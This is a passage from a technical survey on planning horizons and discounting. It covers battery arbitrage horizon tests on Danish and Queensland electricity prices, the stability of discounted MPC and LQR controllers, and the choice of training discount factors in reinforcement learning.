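Either problem may have several equally profitable solutions, and one matching pair is enough. If the first two solutions do not match, Prat and colleagues solve a third problem that minimizes the gap between the two levels while keeping both profits at their maximum.

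The test is simple enough to do by hand for the Portuguese battery with 100 kWh at 23:00. The decision horizon is the hour until midnight.

| End of the planning horizon | Level at midnight if the plan ends empty | Level at midnight if the plan ends full |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 0 kWh | 200 kWh |
| 02:00 | At most 79 kWh | At least 100 kWh |
| 04:45 | At most 100 kWh | At least 100 kWh |

Between midnight and 04:45, the building can use all 95 kWh that the battery can deliver, so even the plan that ends empty can leave the battery idle until midnight. Both plans can hold 100 kWh then, so a planning horizon of 5 hours and 45 minutes is long enough. Prices after 04:45 cannot make it a mistake to hold the energy until midnight.

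The controller has to carry out the solution common to both plans. The plan that ends with an empty battery would save just as much by supplying the building before midnight, but the controller would then lose 19 cents if it had to refill the battery for the next day.

### Why the test works

The proof uses the fact that a higher final level never requires a lower level earlier on. The plans that end empty and full therefore form lower and upper boundaries, and for any final level in between, some optimal plan stays within them. Prat and colleagues show that if an optimal plan crosses the upper boundary and later returns, they can shift charging or discharging between the two crossing times, without changing the profit, until the plan stays below the boundary.

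Events after the planning horizon affect present decisions only by determining which final storage level is best. If the two boundaries meet at the end of the decision horizon, the storage level there is the same whatever the final level, so those events cannot change earlier decisions. Otherwise, the best decision still depends on later prices.

Earlier researchers had found a simpler test. If the planned schedule both fills and empties the storage completely, the horizon is long enough. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it cannot identify the shortest adequate horizon.

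### When no horizon is long enough

Some price sequences never pass the test. Suppose a battery with 5% losses each way can fill or empty in one step and is now partly full. The price for both buying and selling is 10 cents now and 9.5 cents at every later step. Selling a stored kilowatt-hour now earns 9.5 cents, and replacing it later costs 10 cents. The plan that ends empty sells now because every later price is lower. The plan that ends full keeps its energy because selling and rebuying would lose half a cent per kilowatt-hour. The two plans therefore disagree at the first step, however long the horizon is.

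According to Prat and colleagues, this happens in general if all later prices are below the current price but above the current price multiplied by the round-trip efficiency. This range is wider for a less efficient battery. They expect discounting to make adequate horizons more common and shorter, but they did not study this. A horizon that is adequate for a discounted sum may also be too short for an undiscounted bill.

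If a horizon fails the test, the gap between the two plans gives a limit on the possible loss. Let s̲ and s̄ be the levels of the two plans at the end of the decision horizon, and let s be the level that the controller chooses between them. If later prices stay between C̲ ≤ 0 and C̄ ≥ 0, the loss is at most

$$\Delta + \max\left\{ -\underline{C}\,\frac{s-\underline{s}}{\eta_c},\;\; \overline{C}\,\eta_d\,(\overline{s}-s) \right\}.$$

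Here Δ is the profit the controller gives up within the decision horizon by choosing s instead of the most profitable level between s̲ and s̄, and η_c and η_d are the charging and discharging efficiencies. The first term in the brackets covers the case where the controller keeps too much energy and misses a chance to charge at the lowest price. The second covers the case where it keeps too little and misses a chance to sell at the highest price. The formula assumes that the controller makes no further mistakes after the decision horizon.

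The limit is usually far above the actual loss. If the Portuguese controller plans until 02:00 and keeps 79 kWh instead of 100, the formula gives a limit of €4.00 for prices between 0 and 20 cents, but the actual loss is 19 cents. In one of Prat and colleagues' examples, the limit was €64.74, or 2,400%, and the actual loss was zero.

### Required horizons on Danish prices

Prat and colleagues applied the test to three months of day-ahead prices from western Denmark, starting in September 2024, with a decision horizon of 24 hours. They compared four storage systems. The fast system holds 10 kWh, charges and discharges at 1 kW, and is 90% efficient each way. An inefficient version is only 60% efficient each way but takes as long to fill and empty. The slow system has the same power as the fast one but holds 50 kWh, and a leaking version of it loses 1% of its stored energy every hour.

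The required planning horizon varied from day to day and reached 410 hours, about 17 days. For the fast systems it was often above 48 hours, a common choice in practice, and for the slow systems always well above that.

The table shows the profit with an adequate horizon and the share of that profit lost by planning over shorter ones. The one-day plans had to end at their initial level, and this requirement also affected the two-day plans.

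| Storage | Profit with an adequate horizon | Lost with one day | Lost with two days | Lost with five days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | €40.85 | 16% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Fast, inefficient | €18.04 | 41% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Slow | €59.23 | 36% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Slow, leaking | €40.76 | 127% | 49% | 0.2% |

The leaking system lost the most because its best strategy was to stay nearly empty, but the shorter plans kept it closer to half full. Holding 25 kWh at a leakage of 1% per hour wastes about 6 kWh a day. With one-day plans, the system made a loss of €10.86 over the three months.

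The five-day plans earned almost the full profit, although the exact requirement was sometimes more than three times as long. A plan can therefore fail the test and still earn nearly as much as a longer one would. A designer should also compare the profits of shorter and longer plans on past prices before paying for longer forecasts.

The storage's capacity and its charging and discharging rates set a minimum planning horizon, whatever the prices. After the decision horizon, the controller must have enough time to reach either the upper or lower storage limit from the same level. The slow system gains 0.9 kWh per hour when charging and loses 1.11 kWh per hour when discharging, so with a 50 kWh range this takes at least 25 hours. If the system starts half full, no planning horizon below 49 hours can pass the test. The actual requirements were much longer because they also depend on prices.

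The order of the prices affects the required horizon as much as their size does. For the fast system on 5 January 2024, the required horizon was 88 hours. Prat and colleagues kept the first day unchanged and rearranged the later prices within those 88 hours. With the prices in increasing order, the required horizon fell to 36 hours, because it was soon clear that the battery should discharge on the first day and recharge at the low prices that followed. Decreasing order gave 74 hours, and a random order gave 91. None of the simple price statistics they tried, such as the spread of prices or the similarity between successive days, predicted the required horizon well.

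Prat and colleagues therefore suggest running the test on past prices and choosing a horizon that would have been long enough on most or all days. Finding the shortest adequate horizon for one day typically took less than 10 seconds and at most about 80.

### Checking every decision

Ofoe, Wang and Wu (2025), in *On The Detection of Minimum Forecast Horizon For Real-Time Scheduling*, use a more direct check. They first optimise the whole price series at once. They then simulate a controller that replans every hour with a shorter horizon, and compare each of its decisions with the full solution. A horizon passes if all the decisions match.

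They tested a 10 MWh, 1 MW battery with 85% efficiency each way and 1% leakage per hour on 2,184 hours of Danish prices from early 2024. A 60-hour horizon reproduced every decision, while a 4-hour horizon lost more than 40% of the profit. With 90% efficiency and no leakage, none of the horizons they tried, up to 88 hours, reproduced every decision.

The test by Prat and colleagues can reject an adequate horizon if the user solves the two problems only once and compares the results. When a problem has several optimal solutions, a solver may return two that differ at the end of the decision horizon even though a matching pair exists. Ofoe and colleagues usefully point out this risk, but their objection does not apply to the full method, which has included a search for a matching pair since the first version of Prat and colleagues' paper.

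Comparing decisions has a similar weakness, because two schedules can earn the same profit and still differ from hour to hour, and the check counts every difference as a failure. The negative result for horizons up to 88 hours therefore does not show that those horizons lost money. A longer horizon may also be adequate, since Prat and colleagues found that some systems need horizons well above 88 hours.

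A formula would avoid these repeated calculations. Ofoe, Liu and Wu (2026), in *Analytical Framework for Forecast Horizon Determination of Real-Time Energy Storage System Scheduling*, derive one from a discount factor. If no reward exceeds R, all rewards after T steps together contribute at most γ^T R/(1−γ). To keep this below a tolerance ε, the horizon must satisfy

$$T \ge \frac{\ln\!\big(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/R\big)}{\ln \gamma}.$$

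The required horizon grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the formula gives no finite horizon for an undiscounted bill. Ofoe, Liu and Wu calculate γ from the battery's leakage, efficiency and size, and get values from 0.42 to 0.84 per hour. For a 10 MWh, 1 MW battery, γ is 0.765, so a saving 12 hours away counts for 4% of its value. Such heavy discounting is hard to justify by the battery's efficiency, because the energy lost in charging and discharging does not depend on the time between them.

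The derivation also assumes that a small error in the total value leaves the first decision unchanged. In one test with a tolerance of about 0.5%, the formula gave a horizon of 8 hours, and the resulting profit deviated from the benchmark by 2.2%. The formula may give a useful first estimate, but the designer still has to check the result against actual prices.

### Uncertain prices and large batteries

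In all these tests, the controller knows the prices within the planning horizon, so planning too far ahead only adds computing time. When the controller relies on forecasts, it can also reduce profit, because forecast errors usually grow with distance into the future. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling across Data Uncertainty, Battery Design* (de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a sufficient horizon, beyond which more accurate information makes no difference, from the horizon that earns the most with imperfect forecasts.

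One study simulated batteries with different speeds on artificial prices and forecasts, and compared the results with real market data. Larger forecast errors shortened the most profitable horizon for all types of battery. Fast batteries are less affected because they can complete a cycle while forecasts are still fairly accurate. Slow storage, such as flow batteries and hydrogen, needs a longer horizon and so relies on less certain prices. A designer can give later steps less weight instead of shortening the plan.

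If reliable forecasts end before an adequate horizon does, the controller needs to plan as far ahead as the forecasts allow and assign a terminal value to the energy left at the end of the plan. Prat and colleagues do not determine which final energy level would minimise the expected loss in this case.

Their guarantee also requires that the storage is too small to affect the market price. A very large battery raises the price when it charges and lowers it when it discharges, so its two test plans would face different prices, and agreement between them would no longer prove that the horizon is long enough. The guarantee covers several storage systems in one network, batteries behind a building's meter, time-of-use tariffs and demand charges, provided that the rest of the problem is linear.

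## Weighting near and far steps in a controller that keeps replanning

A controller that replans carries out only the first part of each plan. The later part matters only because it influences the first decisions, so the weights that lead to the best first decisions may differ from the weights in the true objective. A designer can therefore judge a controller by an undiscounted objective and still give distant steps less weight inside each plan.

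Giving later steps smaller weights helps if distant forecasts are systematically too extreme. The usual reason for doing so is that forecasts get worse with distance, but larger errors alone do not justify smaller weights. If every forecast price is the correct average of the prices that might occur, the expected revenue of a fixed schedule is the unweighted sum of its forecast revenues, however uncertain the later ones are.

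A discount moves every forecast price towards zero, but an exaggerated forecast should move towards the usual price. Suppose the evening price is usually $120 per MWh, the forecast for tomorrow is $600, and on average only a quarter of such a deviation materialises. The expected price is then $240, which a weight of 0.4 on the forecast would give. But the same weight would reduce an ordinary forecast of $120 to $48, which is far too low.

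### A year of trading in Queensland

Bhattacharjee (2025), in *Uncertainty Discounting in Deterministic Black Box Price Predictions for Energy Arbitrage*, tried giving later steps less weight in a simulation of the University of Queensland's battery, which earns money by buying electricity at low prices and selling it at high ones. The battery stores 2.2 MWh and charges or discharges at up to 1.1 MW. Queensland's electricity prices are among the most volatile in Australia, with 185 events above AU$500 per MWh in 2024.

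The Australian Energy Market Operator publishes new price forecasts every half hour. They extend to the end of the next market day, 16 to 40 hours ahead, and give a single price for each half hour with no range of uncertainty. In a simulation covering November 2023 to November 2024, the controller planned over the whole forecast, carried out the first half hour of the plan and then planned again. Bhattacharjee applied the weights only when planning and calculated profit from the actual prices.

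The study compared three weighting formulas. In the table, k is the number of half-hour steps ahead, T is the number of steps in the plan, and γ₀ is a parameter that Bhattacharjee set to 0.95 or 0.99.

| Weights | Formula | Last weight in a 40-hour plan | Profit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 100% | AU$230,700 | |
| Ordinary discount, γ₀ = 0.99 | γ₀^k | 45% | AU$256,313 | 11.1% |
| Ordinary discount, γ₀ = 0.95 | γ₀^k | 1.7% | AU$282,016 | 22.2% |
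| Simulated annealing, γ₀ = 0.95 | exp(−γ₀k/T) | 39% | AU$272,035 | 17.9% |
| Cosine | ½ + ½ cos(πk/T) | 0.04% | AU$268,877 | 16.5% |

The discounted runs in the table also include a penalty on high power, which is stronger for distant steps. Without this penalty, the controller with the best discount still earned about AU$281,180, so nearly all of the gain came from the discount weights.

The formula named after simulated annealing is also an ordinary discount, but its factor depends on the length of the plan. With γ₀ = 0.95, the factor is 0.988 per step for the longest plans and 0.971 for the shortest. The profit with this formula was between those for 0.99 and 0.95, so among the ordinary discounts, profit was higher when the weights declined faster. The study tried no factor below 0.95, so a lower one might have produced more profit.

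### How the discount changes the trades

Suppose the battery is full, the price is $150 per MWh, and the forecast shows $300 in 20 hours. With equal weights, the controller waits. With γ = 0.99, the later price counts as $201, and the controller still waits. With γ = 0.95, it counts as $39, so the controller sells now.

The discount therefore makes the controller sell earlier. It also delays purchases until a profitable sale is near, as it did for the Portuguese battery. Under the storage rule given earlier, with γ = 0.95, buying at $50 to sell at $150 looks worthwhile only if the sale is less than 11 hours away. Selling early loses money whenever a distant price spike does arrive, but it helps if such spikes tend to shrink or disappear first, because the controller does not pass up a good price for one that never comes.

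The limit on battery use may have contributed to the gain. Each plan could charge and discharge a combined total of 2.2 MWh per day of its length, or about 3.7 MWh over 40 hours. Bhattacharjee included this limit to reduce wear, but each new plan received a full allowance regardless of earlier battery use. A controller with equal weights saves its allowance for the best prices in the forecast, which may be a day away, while a discounted controller uses it early and gets a new one half an hour later. The discounted controllers may therefore have earned more partly by charging and discharging the battery more. The study does not report the total energy moved or subtract a cost for wear.

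Two details of the equations affect the profit figures. The study gives the battery an efficiency of 0.95, but the equation for stored energy applies this factor so that no energy is lost over a full charge and discharge. The profit formula also multiplies megawatts by dollars per megawatt-hour without the factor of one half needed for a half-hour step. If the calculation followed the printed formula, the dollar amounts are double what they should be, though the percentages are unaffected.

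### How far the Queensland result extends

All 36 discounted runs earned at least 11% more than the undiscounted one, so a lucky choice of settings cannot explain the whole gain in that year. But the study covers only one battery in one market, and Bhattacharjee compared the settings on the same year of prices that produced the 22% figure. A designer who has to choose γ in advance should expect a smaller gain, and a year with fewer or better-forecast price spikes could give a different result.

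The study also leaves open whether a discount is the best remedy. With γ = 0.95, the effective horizon is 20 steps, or 10 hours, and a 10-hour plan with equal weights might have earned as much. In the simulations by de-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues, larger forecast errors did make shorter horizons more profitable.

Another alternative is to forecast probabilities for different prices, which helps to distinguish a doubtful spike from a reliable evening peak. *A probabilistic forecast methodology for volatile electricity prices* (2023) evaluates such forecasts for the Australian market by using them to schedule home batteries. Running the discounted controllers on the same task would show which approach earns more.

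Prakash found in *Balance of Power* that large errors in the operator's price forecasts were becoming more frequent and more severe, and that relying on these forecasts could reduce a battery's trading revenue by 6% to about 50%.

### Why equal weights can make a controller wait forever

Equal weights can fail even with perfect forecasts, because each plan has an artificial end. The problem arises in economic MPC, which minimises a cost such as money or energy directly instead of tracking a set point. It occurs when the best long-run operation is a repeating cycle and the plan has no terminal conditions (neither a terminal value nor a required final state).

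Schwenkel, Hadorn and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation*, discuss a small example. A system can stay idle at a cost of 1 per step, or pay 1 to enter a cycle whose steps cost 0 and 1.5 in turn. The cycle costs 0.75 per step on average, so the system should enter it. With a three-step horizon, the controller compares these plans:

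| Plan | Cost of each step | Equal weights | Weights 1, ⅔, ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the cycle now | 1, 0, 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Wait one step, then enter | 1, 1, 0 | 2.0 | 1.67 |

With equal weights, waiting has the lower planned cost because it pushes the high-cost step past the end of the plan. The same comparison recurs each time the controller replans, so it keeps waiting and never enters the cycle. A longer plan does not help, because the planned cost of waiting is lower by 0.5 at every odd horizon of three or more steps. With falling weights, the high-cost last step counts for less, and the controller enters the cycle at once.

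Schwenkel and colleagues proved that linear weights solve this problem for a broad class of systems. When step k of an N-step plan has weight (N − k)/N, the long-run average cost approaches the lowest possible value as the horizon grows. The proof requires that the controller can reach the cycle in a limited number of steps and steer freely near it. It also requires strict dissipativity, which roughly means that any departure from the cycle has a net cost, even after counting temporary gains from the system's state.

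A fixed discount factor does not give this guarantee, because its weights add up to less than 1/(1−γ) however long the plan is. Suppose entering a better cycle costs an extra 10 once and then saves 0.25 per step. With γ = 0.95, the savings are worth at most 0.25 × 20 = 5, so the controller never enters the cycle. Linear weights add up to (N + 1)/2 for a plan of N steps. This sum has no upper limit, and the same savings exceed 10 once the plan has 80 steps.

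A designer can also prevent endless waiting by carrying out a whole cycle before replanning, but must know the length of the best cycle in advance. Schwenkel and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated oscillator with a six-step cycle. From one starting point, the controller with equal weights stayed where it was for horizons of 15, 21, 27 and so on. Linear weights gave the best long-run cost for every horizon of at least 15 steps, and carrying out six steps before each replanning did so for every horizon of at least 11. But linear weights reached the cycle at a lower cost, because the six-step method still began by waiting.

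### Which falling weights work

Schwenkel, Briem and colleagues (2024), in *On discount functions for economic model predictive control without terminal conditions*, extended the guarantee from linear weights to many other shapes. They describe the weights by a function β(k/N) of how far along the plan a step is. The function must meet these conditions:

- it starts at 1 and reaches 0 at the end of the plan;
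- it never rises and has no jumps;
- it is still falling as it reaches the end, a condition that mainly simplifies the proof;
- it has the same shape for every horizon.

The last condition excludes some seemingly harmless weights. If the weights fall in pairs, with two successive steps sharing each weight, the controller in the small example again waits forever.

The shape of the weights strongly affects how long the plan must be. In one example with a two-step cycle, linear weights needed a horizon of at least 11 steps, and the quadratic shape 1 − (k/N)² needed 9. Weights that stayed at 1 for the first half of the plan and then fell linearly to 0 needed only 7. Equal weights achieved the best long-run cost only with a horizon of 3.

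Falling weights may bring no benefit if the best operation is a steady state instead of a cycle. In a model of economic growth, bringing the average cost within 10⁻¹⁰ of the optimum took 11 steps with equal weights, 17 with half-linear weights and about 60,000 with linear weights. Schwenkel and colleagues suggest half-linear weights as a generally good choice for cycles, but they base this on a few examples.

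None of the weights in the Queensland study meets all the conditions. The ordinary discounts do not reach zero at the end of the plan, and the cosine weights flatten out there. The theorems assume an exact model and a cost function that does not change over time, so they do not cover errors in price forecasts and do not contradict the higher profits found with these weights. Half-linear weights would still be worth including in a similar battery trial, since they keep the near part of the plan undistorted.

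### When returning to the set point looks too expensive

Many controllers have to bring a system back to a set point and keep it there, for example by holding a pendulum upright. Engineers call the controlled system stable if, after a small disturbance, it stays close to the set point and returns to it. A discount can make the effort of a correction outweigh its benefit, because the effort comes now and most of the benefit comes later, when it counts for less.

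A system with one state variable shows how this happens. Let x be the distance from the set point and u the control action. The next state is 2x + u, so without control the distance doubles at every step. The cost of each step is x² + u², and the task never ends. The lowest discounted cost from x has the form Px², and the best action multiplies the distance at each step by

$$\frac{2}{1+\gamma P}, \qquad\text{where}\qquad P = 1 + \frac{4\gamma P}{1+\gamma P}.$$

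The distance shrinks only if γP is greater than 1, which requires γ above 1/3.

| γ | Distance multiplied at each step by | Distance after 10 steps, starting at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.00007 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.38 | 25 |

With γ = 0.2, the controller could return the system to the set point in one step for a total cost of 1² + 2² = 5. Letting the distance from the set point grow by 38% per step has a discounted cost of only 2.24. The undiscounted cost rises by 91% at every step, so its sum is infinite, but the weight falls by 80% per step, which keeps the discounted sum finite.

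If the next state is ax + u with a greater than 1, and the cost is qx² + u², the controller returns to the set point only if

$$\gamma > \frac{a-1}{q + a(a-1)}.$$

The threshold can be close to 1 if the system drifts slowly and control is heavily penalised. For a drift of 1% per step (a = 1.01) and q = 0.0001, γ has to be above 0.98.

### Conditions for linear systems

In *Discounted LQR*, de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025) studied when the optimal controller is stable for a discounted linear-quadratic problem, which has linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In their two-variable example, the controller is stable for a discount factor γ below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12, and stable above 0.12. The system returns to its set point without any control, so in the middle range the optimal controller destabilises a stable system.

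If the model is known, the test is simple. The designer calculates the matrix that takes the controlled system from one state to the next and checks that all its eigenvalues have absolute values below 1. A learning controller may have only an estimate of the value function, so de Brusse and colleagues also derived conditions based on that function. The optimal controller is stable if

$$Q + \gamma^2 P B R^{-1} B^{\top} P - (1-\gamma)P \succ 0.$$

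Q and R are the cost weights on the state and the action, B describes how the action affects the state, and P is the matrix that defines the value function. The notation ≻ 0 means the matrix on the left is positive definite.

An older condition leaves out the middle term, so it is stricter. For the one-variable system above, it guarantees stability only for γ above 0.75, while the new condition gives the exact threshold of 1/3. In the two-variable example, the new condition guarantees stability for γ from 0.30 upward, and a different earlier condition does so only from 0.97 upward. De Brusse and colleagues also give an exact condition, which adds an adjustable quadratic term to the value function.

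If γ has to stay low, the designer can replace the optimal controller with a stable one that is as close to it as possible. When de Brusse and colleagues did this in the same example, the discounted cost rose by less than 0.1%. A second method, which minimised a guaranteed limit on the cost, raised it by up to 30%.

The danger also arises in continuous time. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) shows that a continuous-time linear-quadratic problem has a stabilising solution only if the discount is slow enough. *Stability analysis of optimal control problems with time-dependent costs* (Benahmed, Postoyan and colleagues, 2022) gives stability conditions for nonlinear systems whose costs change over time, with ordinary discounting as a special case.

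Random disturbances can keep pushing a system away from its set point, so a weaker goal is recurrence, meaning that the system keeps returning to a region around that point. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) proves recurrence for discounted controllers under suitable conditions, with the discount factor as the adjustable setting.

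### Discounting with an inaccurate model

A controller usually plans with a model, built from physical equations or data, that differs from the real system. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2026) derives guarantees for this case, for both discounted and undiscounted plans with quadratic costs. The allowed model error grows in proportion to the size of the state and the action, so the model must be exact at the set point but may be less accurate further away.

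The guarantee also depends on a number B, which describes how hard the model is to control. From any state, the lowest undiscounted cost of returning to the set point is at most B times the immediate cost of being in that state. The real system is stable, for starting states in a suitable region, if

$$B\,\kappa + B(1-\gamma) + B^2 e^{-N/B} < 1.$$

The term Bκ accounts for model error, B(1−γ) for the discount and B²e^(−N/B) for the finite horizon of N steps. With an exact model and an unlimited horizon, the guarantee holds only when γ is above 1 − 1/B. For the one-variable system above, B is 4.24, so this threshold is 0.76, although the controller is stable for any γ above 1/3.

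A lower γ increases the term B(1−γ) but reduces κ. Model errors can accumulate along a plan, and discounting gives less weight to the later steps, where the predicted state may be furthest from the real one. Discounting can therefore let the guarantee hold under larger model errors. This effect is separate from the statistical benefit of a low discount factor when the model is learned from little data.

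Earlier guarantees weakened as the horizon grew, because their bounds on accumulated error grew with it. Moldenhauer and colleagues showed that a stable controller counteracts this accumulation, so a longer plan doesn't require an ever more accurate model.

They illustrated the result with an inverted pendulum and a controller that acts every 0.1 seconds. B is about 9.6, so a discount factor of 0.95 contributes 0.48 to a total that the condition limits to 1. With long horizons, the guarantee still tolerates a larger model error at γ = 0.95 than without a discount, because the reduction in κ more than compensates. Even with an exact model, the guarantee fails for γ below about 0.90.

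The pendulum example compares only the guaranteed limits, which Moldenhauer and colleagues think are still fairly conservative, so it does not show that the discounted controller performs better. The model error in the example comes from solving known equations numerically and is about 1.5 parts in a million, far less than one would expect from a model learned from noisy measurements.

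## Choosing the discount used in training when the goal is an undiscounted sum

A learning controller estimates future returns from limited, noisy experience, and a discount makes them easier to estimate. A controller trained with γ below 1 can therefore earn a higher undiscounted return than one trained with γ = 1. Tessler and Mannor trained the one-legged robot Hopper with discount factors from 0.9 to 1 and scored it each time on the undiscounted sum of rewards. The score was highest near 0.99. Lower values made the controller too short-sighted, and higher values made learning unstable.

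Statisticians call these two sources of error bias and variance. The bias of a training discount is the return lost because the discounted total favours a different policy. It is zero above the critical discount factor, and below that, more data does not reduce it. The variance comes from learning on a limited sample and shrinks as the sample grows. Raising γ usually reduces bias but increases variance, so the best training discount depends on the amount of data as well as the task.

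### Noise in the learning targets

A critic learns by moving its estimates towards targets calculated from experience. One common target is the Monte Carlo return, the total of the rewards that actually followed a state until the episode ended. If every reward contains independent noise of the same size, the noise in a T-step return is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma^{2T}}{1-\gamma^{2}}}$$

times the noise in a single reward, measured as a standard deviation.

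| γ | Noise over 96 steps | Noise over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| 0.999 | 9.4 | 20.8 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 31.6 |

Removing a discount of 0.99 makes the target about 4.5 times as noisy over 1,000 steps, but only 1.5 times as noisy over 96 steps. If the noise affects all steps in the same direction, as a cloudy day does for solar output, the first ratio rises to 10 and the second is almost unchanged. The case for a training discount is therefore weaker for a one-day battery schedule of 96 steps than for the 1,000-step robot tasks that many researchers use as benchmarks.

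### How bootstrapping errors accumulate

A bootstrapped target contains only one observed reward, so it is less noisy than a Monte Carlo return, but it passes on errors in the critic's estimates. If each update in a 96-step day adds an error of one cent, the estimate at the last step is one cent too high, the estimate before it is 1 + γ cents too high, and the error keeps accumulating back to the first step. There it reaches 96 cents with γ = 1, 62 cents with γ = 0.99 and 20 cents with γ = 0.95. In a 1,000-step episode, the same error per update adds up to €10 with γ = 1 and €1 with γ = 0.99.

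*AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one purpose of a training discount as shortening the horizon over which errors compound. Only errors that differ between actions do harm, because an error that is equal for all actions does not change which one looks best. These differing errors also have more steps to grow when γ is high.

### Fewer policies to overfit

A controller that learns a model from limited data may choose a policy that looks good only because the model is wrong. Nan Jiang and colleagues proved in 2015 that planning with a lower discount factor limits this kind of overfitting. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the bound in the following form, where γ belongs to the true objective and γ̂ ≤ γ is the discount factor used for planning. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at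 most

$$\frac{\gamma-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma)(1-\hat\gamma)}\,R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\,\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{\delta}}.$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- R_max is the largest possible reward, and no reward is negative.
- |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.
- n is the number of times the data includes each action in each state.
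- |Π_γ̂| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ̂, given the known rewards but any possible transition probabilities.

The first term is the bias, which is zero if γ̂ = γ. With γ = 0.99 and γ̂ = 0.9, it is 90 R_max, although the largest possible return is only 100 R_max.

The rest of the bound is the variance term, whose factor 1/(1−γ̂)² is 100 at γ̂ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ̂ = 0.99. Because the amount of data, n, is under a square root, raising γ̂ from 0.9 to 0.99 requires about 10,000 times as much data to keep this term constant.

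At γ̂ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so the known rewards determine a single best policy. As γ̂ rises, more policies could be optimal. Arumugam and colleagues counted them in random problems with ten states and two actions, and fitted the formula 11e^γ̂ − 10, which gives 1 policy at γ̂ = 0 and about 20 at 0.99, out of 1,024 in total. The bound depends only on the logarithm of this count, so in these problems the count matters far less than the factor 1/(1−γ̂)².

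The bound is too loose to use for choosing γ̂. For the same random problems with γ = 0.99, the best choice according to the bound is γ̂ = 0 with fewer than 50,000 samples and γ̂ = 0.99 with more than 900,000. But when Arumugam and colleagues measured the actual loss with only 5 to 50 trajectories of ten steps each, intermediate values were best, and the best value rose with the amount of data.

The bound also becomes infinite at γ = 1. For a task of T steps, however, the same argument gives a finite limit on the bias:

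$$\left(T - \frac{1-\hat\gamma^{\,T}}{1-\hat\gamma}\right) R_{\max}.$$

With 96 steps, this is 34 R_max at γ̂ = 0.99 and 4.4 R_max at γ̂ = 0.999, compared with a largest possible return of 96 R_max.

### A penalty on large value estimates

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a lower discount factor is equivalent to adding a regulariser, a penalty that discourages extreme estimates. For an undiscounted goal, the result follows from rewriting the error that drives the bootstrapping update:

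$$r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) \;=\; \gamma\left[\frac{r}{\gamma} + V(s') - V(s) - \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,V(s)\right].$$

The left side is the error with a training discount. The right side is an undiscounted error with three changes: the reward is divided by γ, the step size is multiplied by γ, and an extra term pulls V(s) towards zero. That term comes from a penalty of

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2\gamma}\,V(s)^2.$$

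The coefficient of V(s)² is 0.005 at γ = 0.99 and 0.026 at γ = 0.95. The general result covers any pair of discount factors in which the training one is lower.

The penalty applies only when the learner updates a state, so it has little effect on rarely visited states and none on unvisited ones. Amit and colleagues therefore expected a discount to help most when the data covers all states evenly. They tested this on 1,000 random problems on a four-by-four grid, with a true discount factor of 0.99. With ordinary bootstrapping, a lower γ made the value estimates more accurate when data was scarce. It helped more when the data was evenly distributed, and also when the trajectories moved slowly through the states, which made a short record less representative.

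An ordinary penalty on the critic's parameters gave similar gains on these grids, so a designer can try one before lowering γ. However, the two methods sometimes performed differently when the critic was not a simple table.

### PPO on simulated robots

Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) ran the most thorough test of these explanations in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*. They trained simulated robots with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular actor-critic algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in each update. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, and the state included the time step. They scored the robots on the undiscounted sum.

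Zhang and colleagues used a discount only in the critic. They compared discount factors of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1, tuned the learning rate for each, and averaged results over 30 runs. The best discount factor was below 1 on every task, and γ = 1 usually reduced performance.

To test whether noise explained this, they replaced the critic's Monte Carlo targets with one-step bootstrapped targets. With γ = 1, the change improved performance on four tasks, which suggests that noise was part of the problem. But values of γ below 1 still worked better.

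They then reduced the noise further by resetting the simulator to each state, trying additional actions and averaging the resulting targets. With γ = 0.99, the extra samples generally did no harm. With γ = 1, they significantly reduced performance on four of six tasks. The extra targets relied on the critic's estimates for states outside its training data, and these estimates were probably worse at γ = 1, which reducing the noise cannot correct.

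Another experiment removed the discount altogether. Zhang and colleagues used fixed-horizon learning, a method by Kristopher De Asis and colleagues, in which the critic estimates the plain sum of the next H rewards. It learns a separate value for every horizon i from 1 to H:

$$V^{i}(s) \leftarrow V^{i}(s) + \eta\,\big[\,r + V^{i-1}(s') - V^{i}(s)\,\big], \qquad V^{0} = 0.$$

A single network produced all these values from shared layers. When it learned only the horizons up to H, the best H was usually below 1,024. When it always learned all 1,024 horizons and the actor used the value for horizon H, H = 1,024 was almost always among the best choices. The actor used the same kind of estimate in both designs, but only the network that learned fewer horizons could specialise in short ones. Long-horizon returns therefore seem harder for a network to represent, as well as being noisier.

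Zhang and colleagues supported this explanation with a calculation that used no sampling. They generated 10,000 random sets of rewards and features for a problem with 100 states and 30 features per state, and computed the best possible fit to the true values for each set. On average, the relative error of the fit grew with γ.

These results show that γ = 1 was a poor choice for this algorithm on long robot tasks. The experiments included no values between 0.995 and 1, a range over which the effective horizon grows from 200 steps to infinity, so a value such as 0.999 might have done better than any of those tested.

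### A reward that changes sign

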